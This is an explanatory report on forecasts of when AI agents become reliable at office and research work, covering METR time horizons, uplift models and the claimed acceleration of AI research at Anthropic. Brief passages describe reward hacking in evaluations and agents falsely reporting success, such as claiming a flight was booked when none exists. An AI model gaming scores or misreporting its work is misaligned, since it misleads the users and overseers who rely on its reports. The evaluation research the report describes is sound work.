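# When will AI agents that search, use software and communicate become reliable?

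## What these agents are and how their ability is measured

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action with a tool, such as a web search or a click in a program, and uses the result to choose its next action, until it finishes the task or gives up. The best agents can now complete some programming jobs that would take a skilled person a full working day. Forecasts of when someone will be able to give an agent an ordinary office task and trust the result range from the next year or two to well over a decade, partly because people measure and predict different things.

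The meaning of "agent" settled only recently. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Willison (2025) defined an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A few weeks later, Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had used a looser definition in its press material, calling an agent a system that can work independently on a user's behalf. That definition assumes this independence, which is the point in dispute. Under Willison's definition, a model that runs tools in a loop is an agent however badly it does the job, and how independently it can work still has to be tested.

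### One task through the loop

Suppose a manager asks an agent to find three suppliers of cardboard boxes, compare their prices in a spreadsheet, email the best one and deal with the reply. A person might need an hour or two for this, spread over a couple of days.

The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, acts on that text. The harness gives the model the manager's instruction and a list of tools. When the model writes a request to search the web, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. The harness also stores notes from earlier steps. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* distinguishes the harness, which runs this loop, controls when it stops and handles errors, from the scaffold, which is the instructions and tools the model works from. Many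 writers use either word for both together.

The agent begins by trying a few search queries, opening some pages and copying out prices. A page may be two years old, belong to a reseller or leave out delivery charges, and the agent may also fill a gap with a figure that no page contains.

The agent then makes the spreadsheet, either by writing the file with code or by operating the spreadsheet program as a person would, through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The second method is called "computer use". At this step the agent may click the wrong cell, or put a price per box beside a price per hundred boxes, and the sheet will still look tidy.

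The agent then emails the supplier at the top of the list. Unlike an error in the spreadsheet, a sent email can't be corrected, and loose wording may commit the firm to an order. Two days later the supplier replies that the price applies only to orders above a thousand boxes, so the comparison no longer holds. A competent agent would reopen the spreadsheet, perhaps email the runner-up, or ask the manager what to do, while a poor one would thank the supplier and report success.

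*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that agents act over many turns and change their surroundings as they go, so their mistakes spread and compound. A wrong price recorded in the first hour can end up in a spreadsheet, a ranking and an email. The guide also separates the transcript, the full record of what an agent did and wrote, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. For example, an agent can report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

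Checking the outcome can also be hard. In one flight-booking test, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the test marked the solution as a failure.

### Checkable and subjective work

Developers train an agent's model in two ways. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. This teaches it language and a broad range of facts, but gives it little practice at completing tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model gets that practice by attempting a task many times. Each attempt is scored, and the training process adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

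This second kind of training needs a score, and some work is far easier to score than other work. An output is checkable if a program or a comparison with a known answer can show whether it is right, as when code has to pass a set of tests. It is subjective if marking it takes judgement. The supplier task contains both. A program can confirm that the totals add up and that the email was sent. But it can't use an answer key to decide whether the "best" supplier is the cheapest one or the one likely to deliver on time, or whether the email strikes the right tone with a firm the manager hopes to use for years.

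This distinction matters because AI has progressed faster on tasks whose results are easy to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, such as in choosing a new research direction. Slow feedback is an obstacle even when success is clearly defined. For example, whether a supplier delivers on time is a plain fact, but it becomes known only months after the agent chooses the supplier.

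### The time horizon

The best-known measure of agents' ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%.

METR starts with people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where it has no reliable timing it uses an expert's estimate. Agents then attempt the same tasks, six runs each, and reviewers look through suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Finally METR fits a logistic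 curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards near-certain failure on long ones. In its simplest form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task for a human, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent reaches 80% success when t equals h divided by 4^(1/β). An agent with a four-hour horizon would therefore reach 80% on one-hour tasks if β were 1, but only on fifteen-minute tasks if β were 0.5.

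Two agents with the same headline number can therefore differ considerably in how reliably they do short jobs. The curve's shape is also partly an assumption. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that the fit is very sensitive to results on the easiest tasks, and that reasonable alternative curves cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

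Time-horizon estimates have wide error bars. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. Its estimated 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range is so wide because the test suite has too few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 should take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR later labelled any estimate above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new update, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

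Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take humans two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

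The time horizon measures how difficult a task is. People often mistake it for the length of time an agent can run by itself, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

An agent with a 12-hour horizon may still fail at a two-hour errand about cardboard boxes. METR's tasks come almost entirely from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. None of the tasks involved a back-and-forth with a person, such as dealing with the supplier's awkward reply. A two-hour task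 is also one that a freelancer with no background in the project could do in two hours, whereas the manager's regular assistant has context that the freelancer lacks, such as which supplier let the firm down last spring.

Even within software, an agent's time horizon doesn't mean that users can hand it every shorter task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest. Users who can't tell in advance which kind of task they have must check all the results. METR estimates that some work is worth automating only above 98% success, but its current task suite can't measure horizons at 99%. That would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. METR expects horizons at such levels to follow a similar trend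 to those at 50% and 80%, which is a reasonable guess based on the two trends it can measure.

### Four milestones

Forecasts of "when agents will be able to do the work" may refer to any of four events, which could arrive years apart.

The most easily observed sign of ability is a high benchmark score. Benchmarks favour work that a machine can grade, and such work can also serve as training material, so METR concedes in its January note that it is hard to build gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance at least slightly.

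Reliable unsupervised work requires an agent that gets the job right nearly every time, on the tasks people really have, and reports when it has failed. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a study of agents used by its own researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of the delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help and failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons projected onto METR's scale, at 80% success, are 33 times longer than those OpenAI found in its own work. The exact ratio depends on a conversion between two scales of ability, but the conversion probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

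Automating AI research is a narrower goal, and the one AI companies talk about most. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

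The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines more specific stages of ability. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. They say it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. In the later *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a more advanced stage, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which, roughly, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. They think this stage will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

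None of this is a forecast about purchasing departments, because an AI company has advantages that a small firm ordering boxes lacks. The AI company has good reason to concentrate on research, has experts at hand to catch mistakes, and can pay for many failed attempts to get one good result.

The last milestone is the automation of all office work. Lifland and colleagues define this as an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every task, and give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. This is far more than the manager's errand requires. An agent could deal with suppliers reliably, and most users would be glad to have it, even if it remained well short of the best lawyers and strategists. Forecasters watch the automation of research closely because it might bring the other milestones forward by speeding up AI development. But anyone who treats a date for automated research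 as a date for the other milestones is assuming that speed-up without arguing for it.

The most optimistic forecasters expect reliable agents across office and research work by about 2028, largely because they think AI has begun to speed up its own development. Others expect that agents will take over work whose results can be checked in the next few years, but that work requiring judgement will take considerably longer. Still others think reliable agents are a decade or more away even for fairly ordinary jobs, because they expect much slower progress on rare errors, missing context and dealing with other people than on benchmarks.

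## The case that dependable agents arrive by 2028

Most people who expect dependable agents by about 2028 argue that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, and that the resulting burst of progress will enable agents to handle the rest of office work. The AI Futures Project makes this case in the most detail. Dwarkesh Patel, an AI podcast host, accepted a version of it in November 2026, with 2030 as the latest date. Some company leaders hold similar views. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own, better successors) by the end of 2028 at 60%, according to the financial news site Futunn.

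### The time-horizon trend

The simplest argument extends METR's trend. In its January 2026 revision, METR found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If the horizon kept doubling every 196 days, it would reach about 140 hours by January 2028, or three and a half working weeks. Doubling every 131 days would bring it to about 490 hours, and every 89 days to about 2,800, well over a year of full-time work.

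The starting point is nearly as uncertain as the rate. The interval around the 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and growing from the low end to the high end would take about 16 months at the post-2023 rate. The rate also depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR changed its task set in January, the post-2023 doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

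Errors in the human timings seem to matter less for the rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for failed human attempts and rough time estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias that remains untested is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

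The best models have since exceeded the range of the January suite, whose measurements METR does not trust above 16 hours. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, though the results were consistent with roughly on-trend progress. In the same evaluation, the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions and chose poor measures of success in open-ended research. METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects that last several weeks.

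Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 got halfway there within weeks, and by March Cotra expected more than 100 hours. Cotra also suggested that because long projects divide into parts more easily than short ones, agents that could consistently finish 80-hour tasks might be able to take on larger projects, with some acting as managers and splitting the work among the others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a divided project still rely on a shared understanding of the whole that their documents leave out, and splitting up a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months.

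Dependable work also needs a success rate far above 50%. On METR's logistic curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of h reaches 98% success on tasks of length h / 49^(1/β). With a 490-hour horizon, those tasks would be ten hours long if β were 1, but only twelve minutes long if β were 0.5. So even if the trend holds to 2028, agents may not be reliable enough for people to hand over a morning's work without checking it.

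### The uplift model

The AI Futures Project used to rely on time horizons to forecast when its Automated Coder milestone would arrive, the point at which a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity keeps doubling at a steady pace. If U is the uplift today, V the uplift at which the milestone arrives, and D the doubling time, the wait is:

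T = D × log2((V − 1) / (U − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, put today's uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the target at 20x. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or 4.25, doublings. At five months each that is about 21 months, and 21 months from August 2026 is May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

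| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | April 2030 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | early 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |

The 4x comes from an April survey of Anthropic's staff. The 1.2x and 1.04x are the ends of the range in a METR study of programmers. METR considers that range too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Even the lowest starting point delays the milestone by only two years, so the argument depends mostly on the doubling time and on its staying constant for several more doublings.

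The evidence for a short doubling time is mainly self-reports from Anthropic's employees. The uplift they reported rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this doubling time to about 3.5 months, because the latest model in the survey was above Anthropic's long-run trend, and Kokotajlo lengthens it to five, partly in deference to researchers who sense slower growth. They accept that the staff probably overestimate the benefit, but argue that the growth would still be rapid unless the overestimate had also been growing.

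Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal 4x gain would make AI as valuable to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood, an AI safety group, thought this very unlikely. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that a survey of staff offered little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people answer such questions badly. Output figures are also weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day but calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain.

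In August the group's forecasts were more spread out than the worked example suggests. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Three months later the whole group moved its forecasts to 2027, largely because of one investigation. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted free use of the models but no payment.

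METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

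Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the drop, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Mowshowitz (2026) grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at the Mythos generation, followed by progress at the old pace. But the unreleased models continue the faster climb, which makes that interpretation hard to defend.

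A faster pace doesn't show that AI is the cause. METR is confident that growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend but can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

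Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. Its public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

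Data from OpenAI also show an acceleration. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly each one predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) show in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The acceleration at Anthropic is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one company's index, but the faster fall in loss alone isn't enough to tell how much of the work AI did.

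### What the forecasters took from it

Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same number, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it had automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of uplift gave mid-2028. The group's full model gave a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, and a later median when the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May.

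These results agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. Each method depends on METR's estimate of the pace or on what Anthropic and its staff report about themselves, so an error in either would shift several dates at once. The forecasts have also moved a long way in one year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Lifland's median for an Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November Lifland thought the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced system, would probably arrive in 2027. The group named METR's report as the biggest reason for its change of mind.

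Doubling the pace of AI progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) attributes progress to more computing power and better methods. If each had supplied half of past progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra puts the figure at two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

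Better methods in turn need researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress in methods grows with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times the labour. Anthropic's employees informally report about twelve times.

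That is hard to reconcile with the 2x coding speedup that Kokotajlo used in August. Three months of growth at his rate would raise it only to about 2.5x, and AI should speed up coding more than research as a whole. AI may already have been helping far more in August than the forecasters believed, it may have caused less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR supposes, or the square-root assumption may be wrong. If AI caused less of the acceleration, the case for 2027 is much weaker.

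Naam's doubts also rest on two other companies' records of real work. By Naam's calculation, agents reach 80% success on jobs of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. Anthropic has published no comparable data, so it could be ahead. The strongest evidence of acceleration so far comes from Anthropic, which has also disclosed the least detail about it.

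### From automated research to office work

The forecast for office work, such as answering a supplier's email, depends on more than building an automated AI researcher. Automated research must also keep speeding up AI progress, that progress must extend to work whose results are hard to check, and the improved agents must do ordinary jobs consistently.

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) is mainly about how soon AI will automate research. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Early in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. AI's progress in mathematics changed this view. In 2024 AI struggled with school competitions, and in autumn 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

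The philosopher Toby Ord objects that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel largely accepts this, but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, whereas an AI company mostly wants a training method that works, even if no one can explain why. Persistent trial and error on well-defined problems, with ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields, could therefore take AI research a long way. Patel also points to how quickly AI companies are handing work over to their models. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

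Choosing research problems may be harder to automate. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported. A company can let its researchers choose the problems and still work faster, but it would not have the Superhuman AI Researcher that the forecasts describe.

Whether research keeps accelerating depends on a feedback loop, which Davidson (2026) breaks into stages in *Updates from METR report*. More capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks recent evidence greatly strengthens the case for the first link. The second is less certain, because extra labour helps only if there is enough computing power to test new ideas. A doubled pace of research rules out the view that a shortage of computing power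 blocks any large gain, but the shortage could still limit progress later. Some improvements may also appear only in larger training runs, which extra labour cannot replace. Davidson therefore shifted strongly towards expecting automated research early, but only moderately towards expecting the runaway acceleration that might follow.

The AI Futures Project and Patel expect that acceleration to spread well beyond research. They think AI researchers can give office agents the skills they lack, and that a company with a huge automated research staff would do so quickly. Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and considers 2027 possible. The AI Futures Project uses the same reasoning to estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

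This is the least tested part of the case. A researcher can test a training method and soon see whether the model improved, whereas a firm can't rerun a negotiation with a supplier a thousand times. Better research might help by producing models that learn from far fewer examples. But the index METR used covers mostly well-specified tasks, so its faster rise doesn't show that agents are improving as quickly at work like negotiation.

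### If the companies slow down

All of these dates assume that nobody deliberately holds progress back. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts are conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible, and its November forecasts on no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecasters themselves are calling for an urgent pause or a slower pace, because they fear that companies would use a superhuman researcher they had not made safe to build something still more powerful.

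Brinsa recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry in September to slow down. Earlier in the year, Anthropic said it would slow or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware. Competition makes such an agreement difficult.

Companies could also continue their research but keep the best models for internal use. They already have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones, according to the commentator Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Holding back a release delays office agents without necessarily slowing the research behind them. A company could have an automated researcher in 2027 and still sell its customers a much weaker model. A manager who wants an agent to order boxes would then be waiting for the company's safety decisions as well as technical progress.

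## The case that checkable work comes first and judgement later

Other forecasters expect agents to become reliable at different kinds of task at different times, starting roughly with those whose results are easiest to check. On this view, a company might soon leave an agent alone for weeks to rewrite a program, but for years afterwards still want a person to read the agent's letters to customers. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made a detailed case for this view in spring 2026. Two other AI researchers had set out the underlying idea the year before.

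### Why easy checking leads to fast progress

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Jason Wei pointed out that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

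Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when people agree on what a good answer is, a checker can score each answer within seconds and many at once, and the scores closely match quality and rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. Wei expected AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years. One example was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones. Puzzles of this type suit AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and tests them.

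As evidence, Wei notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to mark. But researchers seldom build benchmarks for work they can't mark, so this record provides little information about how AI does on such work.

People can also make a task easier to check by preparing for it. An answer key makes a maths problem easy to mark, and good tests make a program easier to check.

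Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in *Verifiability* in November 2025. In his account, an AI can practise a task if it can start afresh after a failure, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score for each. Where it can't, developers must hope that skills carry over from other tasks, or train the model to imitate people, a method he considers weaker. He expected mathematics and code to advance quickly, and creative work, strategy and tasks that need context and common sense to lag.

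Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), the transcript of a later talk, adds that the order also depends on what AI companies choose to train on. Karpathy recalls that chess ability jumped between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 largely because OpenAI had added a huge amount of chess data. Checkable work may therefore still lag if no company cares about it. Karpathy also describes how uneven the results are. A leading model could reorganise a 100,000-line program, but it recommended walking when he asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away.

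### Greenblatt's argument

Greenblatt had expected agents' 50% time horizons to be about four times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's task suite. But according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the ratio seemed to be around 20 by March 2026, and could plausibly be well over 100. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite, so a ratio of 20 would give 240 hours, or six working weeks, on easily checked tasks. Greenblatt estimated that horizon at between a month and several years, but only for tasks that need few new ideas, and thought it would be far shorter at 90% success.

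According to Greenblatt, easy checking helps in two ways. First, developers can train a model on the task, because a program can score its attempts. Second, the agent can check its own work on the job by writing tests, running them, fixing whatever fails and running them again. A bad decision rarely ruins the project, because the tests expose it and the agent can try something else. An agent with mediocre judgement can therefore make a lot of progress by persisting.

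This leads Greenblatt to divide tasks into three classes:

- Self-checkable tasks are those an agent can check cheaply as it works. An agent rewriting a program to run faster, for instance, can compare the new version's output with the old one's.
- Trainer-checkable tasks are those a developer can score in training but an agent can't easily check on the job.
- Hard-to-check tasks are difficult for both.

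Kim's *Rethinking verifiability* makes a distinction similar to the one between self-checkable and trainer-checkable tasks. A coding problem may come with its own tests, but to mark a competition maths problem, a developer needs the answer, which the model doesn't see.

Greenblatt thinks agents' ability drops much more from tasks they can check themselves to tasks their trainers can check than from those to tasks that are hard to check. Agents' time horizons give this some support, as they were about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's suite, but only two or three times longer on METR's suite than on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. A better harness might narrow the larger gap somewhat, but Greenblatt attributes most of it to the tasks themselves.

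These comparisons don't isolate the three classes, because a company's internal work includes all of them. The smaller ratio also looks doubtful now, since Naam's rough figure for OpenAI's own work, at 80% success, was 33. If the true ratio is anywhere near that, the gap between gradable tests and everyday work is much larger than Greenblatt thought, and reliable office agents are further away.

### What happened when Greenblatt tried it

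Greenblatt also ran agents on two easily checked software projects, each of which would take a person three to thirty years. After one or two hours of written guidance, the agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. In one project, they matched or nearly matched a large closed-source program in some respects, but their program had bugs and lacked some features. In the other, their program looked likely to be mostly worse than the best free alternative. The code was poor in both projects, although Greenblatt later found ways to improve it.

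The agents often chose the wrong priorities and stopped before trying anything difficult. Greenblatt had to remind them which measures mattered and prompt them to continue. Many of their mistakes would have been obvious to someone who barely knew the project, so Greenblatt suspects fifteen minutes of human advice a day would have helped a lot.

The agents did much worse on an AI research task that was also easy to check. They had to improve something that people had already optimised heavily, and they made only a few days' progress, or perhaps a little over a week's. They spent most of their time on small adjustments because they were bad at finding ideas and choosing between them. Easy checking is therefore not always enough. But the mathematical proofs that changed Patel's mind suggest that a lack of ideas is a smaller obstacle now than it was in March, since finding a proof takes ideas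 even though checking one is routine.

These were one person's trials, and Greenblatt didn't disclose what the software projects were. METR and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, have since studied the same question more formally. According to 4o4 AI's *MirrorCode*, they have published preliminary results on whether AI can already complete some coding tasks that take people weeks.

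### Why judgement improves more slowly

Greenblatt uses "taste" to mean good instincts and sensible decisions in cases that aren't straightforward. Agents' lack of taste was the main obstacle when Greenblatt tried to automate small AI safety projects. They made poor choices, or treated a result as good when it wasn't. They could still complete tasks that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, often by doing far more work than a person with better judgement would need to do.

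Greenblatt thinks taste is improving substantially more slowly than agents' general skill, and suggests this is because reinforcement learning seems to improve taste mostly in the subjects a model trains on. In other subjects, taste has to come from pretraining, which Greenblatt estimates is advancing a third to half as fast as AI as a whole. A year of overall progress would then bring only four to six months' worth of progress in taste on those subjects.

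That estimate may already be out of date. Greenblatt said in March that pretraining might advance unusually fast in 2026, and OpenAI's loss figures suggest it did, at least on code. If Greenblatt is right about where taste comes from, judgement should be improving faster too.

METR's test of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, shows that a model can find good ideas without being able to judge them well. According to hugobowne, in *METR*, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, where Opus 4.6 had found two. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, build and test the same insights. Yet the model judged the quality of ideas badly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. A researcher using such a model gets better ideas than before but still has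 to pick out the good ones.

### Greenblatt's dates

In March, Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026, agents would have 50% horizons of years or even decades on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas. Greenblatt's forecasts for broader work were much later. They gave a 26% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, up from an earlier estimate of about 15%.

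Greenblatt's median forecast for "AI R&D parity" was early 2031. That is when the leading AI company would do better to fire everyone working on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. The median forecast for AI that beats top human experts at essentially any remote work was mid-2034, about three and a half years later.

Greenblatt nevertheless expects the step from parity to expert-beating AI to take only about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035. The medians for the two milestones are further apart than that because each stage has some chance of taking a very long time, and the later milestone depends on both. If AI research is automated early, judgement might not lag far behind checkable work.

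These dates may no longer be Greenblatt's view. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) found progress somewhat faster than in earlier years but without a very large jump. In November 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expected Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 to be clearly wrong by mid-2027. The spring 2026 revision was therefore large, and another may be due. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a later piece in which Greenblatt promises to "radically shorten my timelines" if Mythos really made Anthropic's staff four times as productive.

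In August, Lifland and colleagues cited a private estimate from Greenblatt that put the multiplier for AI research labour at only 1.7. Cotra's November estimate, which Greenblatt helped to model, was about ten. If Cotra is right, Anthropic has met the condition Greenblatt set, and the March dates are too late.

### What the view predicts for office work

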